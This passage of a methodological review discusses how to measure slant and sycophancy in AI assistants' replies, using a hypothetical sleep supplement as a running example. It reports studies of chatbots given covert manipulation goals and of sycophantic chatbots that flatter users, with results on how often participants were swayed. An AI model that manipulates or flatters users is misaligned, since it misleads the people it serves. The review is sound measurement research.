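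The raw percentages have problems too, since a preference between two supplements may be easier to strengthen than a plan for investing money. Finance also remains higher on the other measure of belief, how often people switched to the promoted side, where the chatbot told to manipulate succeeded with 65% of people in finance and 55% in health. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have worked so well because a focus group seemed more convincing than analysts or search results. If so, the supposed source of a text is part of its presentation, and a baseline needs to keep it constant too.

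The comparison with the cards therefore does little to isolate the effect of manipulation. Participants in the chatbot group had a conversation of at least five turns, could ask questions, and encountered arguments that the cards did not contain, so the odds ratio combines the effects of all this with that of any manipulation. The comparison is still useful for judging whether a chatbot with an agenda persuades people more than a one-sided leaflet does. The effect of the manipulative instructions is the difference between the two chatbots, which was one point in public policy, seven in finance and nine in health.

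An even-handed chatbot would have been a more informative control. The researchers built one, instructed to help the other party reach a decision, but used it only in simulated conversations. It used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for the model with a covert goal and 64.5% for the model told to manipulate. No participants talked to the even-handed chatbot, so its effect on beliefs is unknown.

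### Choosing the writers

A researcher who wants a human baseline has to choose which human writing to use, because the category includes both World Health Organization fact sheets and political advertisements.

Expert writing is the natural baseline for testing whether an assistant informs people as well as the best available source. Tappin describes a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with material from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. People who used the chatbot sometimes ended up with beliefs at least as accurate as those of people who read the expert material, and sometimes with less accurate ones. These experiments measure content and presentation together. They also set a demanding standard, because many people would never have read the expert material.

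Friends' replies are the right baseline for studying what happens to people who take their troubles to an assistant instead of to someone close. Collecting them would be awkward but possible, since participants could put the same question to a friend and to an assistant, in random order, and share both replies. A friend usually knows things about the situation that the assistant doesn't, so the replies would again differ in content as well as style.

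Strangers suit questions about impartial judgement, as long as the researcher samples their replies instead of taking the most popular one.

Professional persuaders are the relevant comparison for a campaign that might use a chatbot in place of an advertisement. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. But persuaders are the worst of the four baselines for measuring slant. Tappin observes that political advertising is full of spin and selective evidence, so a chatbot that matched it exactly would score zero for slant and could still mislead its users.

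For measuring slant, the writers' instructions matter more than their profession. The writers need the same facts as the assistant, a similar length and a request to inform, and they should not use an assistant to draft the text. Readers should not know who wrote which version. One writer is too few because human answers to the same prompt vary widely. Suppose ten pharmacists each write up the three claims about Lunarel, and their versions leave readers between 47% and 58% confident that it works. The assistant's warm reply, at 66%, is more encouraging than any of them. If the ten versions had ranged from 40% to 70%, the warm reply would fall within the normal range for pharmacists, and the researcher would still have to work out how much confidence the three trials justify.

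## Can a neutral version be built by prompting or rewriting?

Human writers are slow to recruit, and they rarely know exactly what the assistant knows. Researchers can instead remove whatever sways people from the assistant's own replies. Ibrahim, Hafner, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* because they thought an uninstructed model was too sycophantic to be a neutral reference.

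### Removing praise with a second model call

The experiments used three chatbots, all running on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, formatting and conversational style. The sycophantic chatbot was prompted to support the user's views. For the neutral chatbot, the model first wrote each reply under a prompt that favored neither agreement nor disagreement, and a second model call then removed any remaining validation. The challenging chatbot had the neutral chatbot's prompt plus a hidden exchange in which the user supposedly asked the model to point out flaws in their reasoning.

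To check the chatbots, the researchers ran them on benchmarks before the studies, had a language model judge a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how much their chatbot had validated or challenged them. These checks measured how much each chatbot affirmed people, but not whether the chatbots gave the same advice. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, so the studies compare content as well as presentation, although the editing step targeted only affirming language.

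The five studies had 3,075 participants. The numbers in brackets are differences in standard deviations.

| Participants | What they did | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | Rated the support they would want from an AI or from someone close | Wanted more emotional support (0.77) and esteem (0.64) from people |
| 391 | Discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Got more emotional support (0.54) and esteem (0.73) from the sycophantic one |
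| 592 | Did the same, then imagined raising the matter with a friend, relative or partner | After the sycophantic one, expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt they had talked enough (0.26) |
| 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of the three chatbots, or had none | With the sycophantic one, preferred people's advice to the AI's by a smaller margin (0.19) and were less satisfied with their social interactions (0.20) |
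| 500 | Tried all three chatbots and chose one to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |

Participants found the sycophantic chatbot no more informative than the neutral one. The effects on their relationships were small. In the three-week study, for example, satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

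People felt more certain of their views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after the challenging one, but not significantly more than after the neutral one. Without the neutral group, the researchers might have attributed to flattery a difference that came from criticism. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied different questions, but this result adds to the suspicion that their condemning chatbot caused part of the effect they found.

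The group without a chatbot can't serve as a baseline for social satisfaction or for preferring the AI's advice, because its members filled in only the first and last surveys and those questions were in the surveys in between. The study therefore shows that people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported lower social satisfaction than people who used the neutral one, but not whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered it, the neutral one raised it, or both.

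### The editor has a style too

Only the neutral chatbot's replies went through a second call to remove validation, so any other habits of the editing model could also have contributed to the differences. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how such habits can mislead. They tested whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they begin with a vowel, which it presumably should not. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening of each review.

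One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, which nobody had asked for, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them gives the vowel's true effect, which is zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs of replies the same way.

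Rewriting twice removes the error if the rewriter's unwanted changes are equally likely whether it is adding or removing the trait under study, and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on that trait. The first condition is doubtful for tone. For example, a model may cut a caveat to make the text crisper when it removes praise, but not when it adds praise.

The unwanted changes can be large. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. They included an expert's comments on the essays and asked for several kinds of revision. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps"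 and added that the country should wait until it can "truly reap their advantages". The expert's comments may have invited some of these changes, but students who revised their own essays using the same comments made much smaller changes. All three models were small, and stronger models may follow such instructions better.

Prompting a model to preserve a writer's voice does not fully prevent it from changing that voice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models given this instruction still removed words such as "because" from personal stories and made the narration more retrospective.

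### Asking the same question without the opinion

Researchers can avoid using an editor by comparing two of the model's own replies. They ask a question once with the user's opinion and once without it, and treat the second reply as the reference. For example, "I'm sure Lunarel works. Does it help with sleep?" becomes "Does Lunarel help with sleep?"

This isolates only part of a slant. Let *c* be the part that appears in every reply and *u* the part that the user's opinion adds. Then

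slant with the opinion − slant without it = (*c* + *u*) − *c* = *u*

In the earlier example, the sycophantic default left believers 8 points too confident and doubters 8 points too doubtful, so *c* is 0 and the comparison recovers the whole slant. If the default instead leaves everyone 8 points too confident, *u* is 0 and the comparison detects no slant. It would therefore miss the slant of an assistant that congratulates every user and calls every supplement encouraging.

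*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this kind of comparison. It gave nine open models requests for advice, Reddit conflicts and doubtful statements from ELEPHANT, each in eight forms. The neutral form added nothing to the prompt. Six others added a sentence in which the user expressed confidence, doubt, distress or a need for reassurance, or mentioned that other people agreed or disagreed. The last form told the model to judge independently.

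The benchmark gives each model two scores. Base sycophancy is the share of sycophantic replies to the neutral form. Sensitivity is the share of pairs among the eight forms in which one reply is sycophantic and the other is not. Eight forms make 28 pairs, so if *k* of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score for that item is

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28

A model that gives in one time out of eight scores 0.25, and one that gives in four times gets the maximum score of 0.57. A model that gives in all eight times scores 0, the same as one that never gives in.

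Real models come close enough to this for it to matter. On requests for advice, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was sycophantic in 67% of its replies to the neutral form, but its sensitivity was only 0.12. On doubtful statements, a smaller Llama was sycophantic in 50% of its replies to the neutral form, and its sensitivity was 0.23. A researcher who looked only at sensitivity would prefer the first model. Huang and colleagues recommend reading the two scores together.

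Their neutral form contains some opinion too. It keeps the doubtful statement itself, such as a user's belief that somebody is taking them for granted, and it describes a Reddit conflict from the writer's side. Removing these would remove the question. The method works best when the opinion is a separate sentence that the researcher can delete.

### How much does any rewording matter?

When a user asks for reassurance, a model may change its answer because of that request or only because the prompt changed. Huang and colleagues tested this by rewording the added sentences in part of their data. Asking for reassurance raised agreement with doubtful statements by 22 percentage points in the original wording and by 20 on average in two others, so that effect seems real. Expressing distress lowered agreement by 1 point in the original wording and raised it by 1 in the others, which suggests it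 has no effect.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) turn this check into a general control. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The first rate alone could look like gender bias, but the two are statistically indistinguishable. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that changing the gender affects the model's answers more than paraphrasing a sentence does.

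The harmless edit has to be about as large as the one under study. Paraphrases that altered 5% of a text changed a small Llama model's answer to one triage question in 6% of cases, and those that altered 60% changed it in 14%. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore had a model paraphrase each text until it had changed nearly the same share of words as the edit under study.

The researchers then repeated an earlier study of medical triage that had tested style as well as gender. Some edits added doubt ("maybe", "I think") to a patient's description, and others added expressive language ("really", exclamation marks). Only 5 of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases were significant, all of them for expressive language on the smaller of two models. Asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary was not an adequate substitute for the paraphrase control, which eliminated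 12 of the 14 effects (out of 24) that looked real by that measure.

The paraphrase control can hide real effects as well as remove false ones. Paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which makes the comparison too strict, and the triage study had only 100 patient descriptions. Some effects are still detectable with the control. In a test with short biographies, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds that a model would call the person a professor rather than a nurse by about 0.5. The final answer hardly ever changed, so seeing the effect required the model's probabilities.

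These experiments concern models reading prompts, but the same reasoning applies to people reading replies. If a study uses one warm text and one plain text, readers may be responding to a single vivid phrase rather than to warmth. Testing several wordings of each version would show how much belief varies when the tone stays the same. Researchers should also ask how strongly readers believe the claim, not just whether they would buy Lunarel, because a reader may buy it after either reply.

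### Information in the wording

Removing hedges from a text also removes information, and doctors who edit AI-drafted notes of their consultations tend to add more hedges than they remove. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced parts of a draft removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381.

Even wordings that are true in the same circumstances can convey different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two wordings are information equivalent only if readers can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Their encyclopedia entry, *Framing Effects*, gives the example of a research team with a fixed record of successes and failures. People are more likely to cite the team's success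 rate if the team is generally impressive, so a listener who hears it can reasonably think better of the team.

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, put this in terms of probability. If a speaker is more likely to choose wording *A* over wording *B* when some condition *C* holds, then

*P*(*C* | speaker chose *A*) > *P*(*C* | speaker chose *B*)

Suppose the grogginess Lunarel causes is equally likely to be mild or severe. Doctors who know it is mild tell patients that "nine in ten wake up clear-headed" 60% of the time and that "one in ten feels groggy" the other 40%. Doctors who know it is severe use the first wording 20% of the time and the second 80%. A patient who hears the first wording should become 75% confident that the grogginess is mild (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)), and one who hears the second should drop to 33% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8)).

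Now suppose an assistant has learned to sound positive and uses the first wording 90% of the time in both cases. Its choice carries no information about severity, so a reader should stay at 50%. A reader who reads the assistant's wording as a doctor's will still go to 75%. That 25-point increase is slant, although it would have been justified if a doctor had written the same sentence. Whether a wording is slanted can therefore depend on who chose it and why.

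Readers adjust for the speaker to some extent. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people and found that framing had less effect when the speaker and listener were competitors. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording only sometimes reduced the effect. So telling readers that a researcher or a training process fixed the wording may not stop them from drawing inferences from it.

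An even-handed sentence can have the same problem. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people a report saying either that girls do as well as boys at maths or that boys do as well as girls. The first wording makes boys the standard, and more of its readers concluded that boys have more natural skill. Among readers who did not name these sentences as an influence on their judgement, 77% of those given the first wording drew that conclusion, compared with 35% of those given the second. Among readers who did name them, the figures were 51% and 29%. Similarly, a researcher who writes that Lunarel is "as safe as melatonin" makes melatonin the standard.

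*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) adds that some people have no settled preference that a neutral wording could preserve. Someone may not know whether 12 minutes of sleep is worth a one-in-ten chance of grogginess, and could reasonably decide either way. This is another reason to measure what readers believe about the supplement as well as what they choose.

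### Is confidence matched to the evidence a workable standard?

Matching confidence to the evidence would tell an editor which hedges to keep. It first requires a decision about whose confidence counts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a measure called faithful calibration, which compares how decisive each sentence sounds with how confident the model is in it:

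faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − model's confidence|

If a model is 95% confident that Lunarel works and writes a sentence that sounds 95% certain, it gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1, even if the evidence supports only 50%. Faithfulness therefore cannot correct the overconfidence that training produces. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

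Comparing confidence with accuracy avoids this problem, but it requires many questions with known answers. No one knows yet whether a new supplement works, so someone has to estimate the chance from the trials. The careful statistician put it at 50% for Lunarel, but another statistician might disagree.

The next step is to turn the number into words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of hedging expressions with confidence scores from people, which an editor could use to find a phrase that sounds about 50% certain. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a similar list using up to 180 scores per phrase from three small language models. This is cheaper than collecting scores from people, but the models' scores for a word like "probably" may differ from people's.

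This standard is workable for factual questions with checkable answers, and Steyvers and colleagues showed that it brings readers' estimates closer to the model's. It helps less with the Lunarel reply. Every sentence in the plain version reports a result, and "two smaller trials found no difference" needs no hedge because it is true. The doubt is about the conclusion, which the plain reply leaves to the reader. An editor could add that "Lunarel is about as likely to work as not", but that would be a fourth claim, and the warm version would have to make it too. The standard also doesn't address praise, since a perfectly calibrated reply can still congratulate the user on their homework.

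### Building a plain version of the Lunarel reply

A researcher who wanted a neutral reference for the warm Lunarel reply could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Fix the claims.** Write down the three claims with their numbers before editing anything. Decide whether "really encouraging" is a claim or a matter of tone. If it is a claim, both versions need it. Here the researcher treats it as tone, since the trials do not support it.

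2. **Rewrite in both directions.** Have a model turn the warm reply into a plain one, then turn the plain one back into a warm one, and compare the two rewrites. Make several versions of each, preferably with more than one model, so that no single editor's habits decide the result.

3. **Check that the claims survive.** Ask people who have not seen the original to list every claim in each version, and discard any version that has lost or gained one. The warm reply calls the grogginess "a little groggy", which makes the side effect sound milder, so a strict checker would reject it too. An automated checker can help, but its verdict may itself depend on style. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tests for this by measuring how a rewrite changes the probability that a checker gives to a claim being supported.

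4. **Match the length.** Rewriting often changes it: the models in *CLEAR* (2025) shortened arguments by about 5% to 37% on average. The warm Lunarel reply has 79 words and the plain one 42. Bharadwaj and colleagues matched the length of some rewrites by having the model go into more depth on one point, but that would add content here. The researcher can spread the same facts over more words instead:

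> "Three trials have tested whether Lunarel helps with sleep. In the largest, which had 120 adults, people who took Lunarel fell asleep on average 12 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo. The other two trials were smaller and found no difference. About one person in ten who takes Lunarel feels groggy the next morning."

This version has 67 words, which is still shorter than the warm reply by about the length of that reply's opening compliment. Even this padding is not quite neutral, because "the largest" draws attention to the size of the one positive trial.

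5. **Have people rate the tone.** Ask separate groups how warm, how confident and how flattering each version sounds. The two versions should differ in warmth and flattery. Do not ask which version is neutral, since people tend to find a chatbot unbiased when it agrees with them.

6. **Test against several baselines.** Show each version to a different random group of readers and measure their belief that Lunarel works.

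The table uses invented figures to show what the last step might find. The figures for no reply, the short plain reply and the warm reply come from the original example, and the figure for the longer plain reply is new.

| Reference | Belief that Lunarel works | Effect of the warm reply (66) |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 45 | +21 |
| Careful statistician's estimate | 50 | +16 |
| Plain reply, 42 words | 52 | +14 |
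| Plain reply, 67 words | 53 | +13 |
| Default reply to a user with no stated opinion | 66 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the user in the example never gave an opinion. The warm reply is already the assistant's answer to the opinion-free question, so that comparison cannot detect its slant.

Suppose also that five wordings of the longer plain reply leave readers between 51 and 55, and that the warm rewrites from the second step leave them at 64 on average. The gap between warm and plain rewrites is 11 points, much larger than the variation among the plain wordings, so warmth probably accounts for most of the original 13 points. The other 2 may come from changes the rewriter made without being asked.

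The longer plain reply still leaves readers 3 points above the statistician's estimate. This may be because it begins with the one trial that found a benefit. If a version that begins with the two unsuccessful trials leaves readers at 48, the researcher can show each version to half of the control group. The group's average would then be 50.5, which is closer to the estimate than either version alone.
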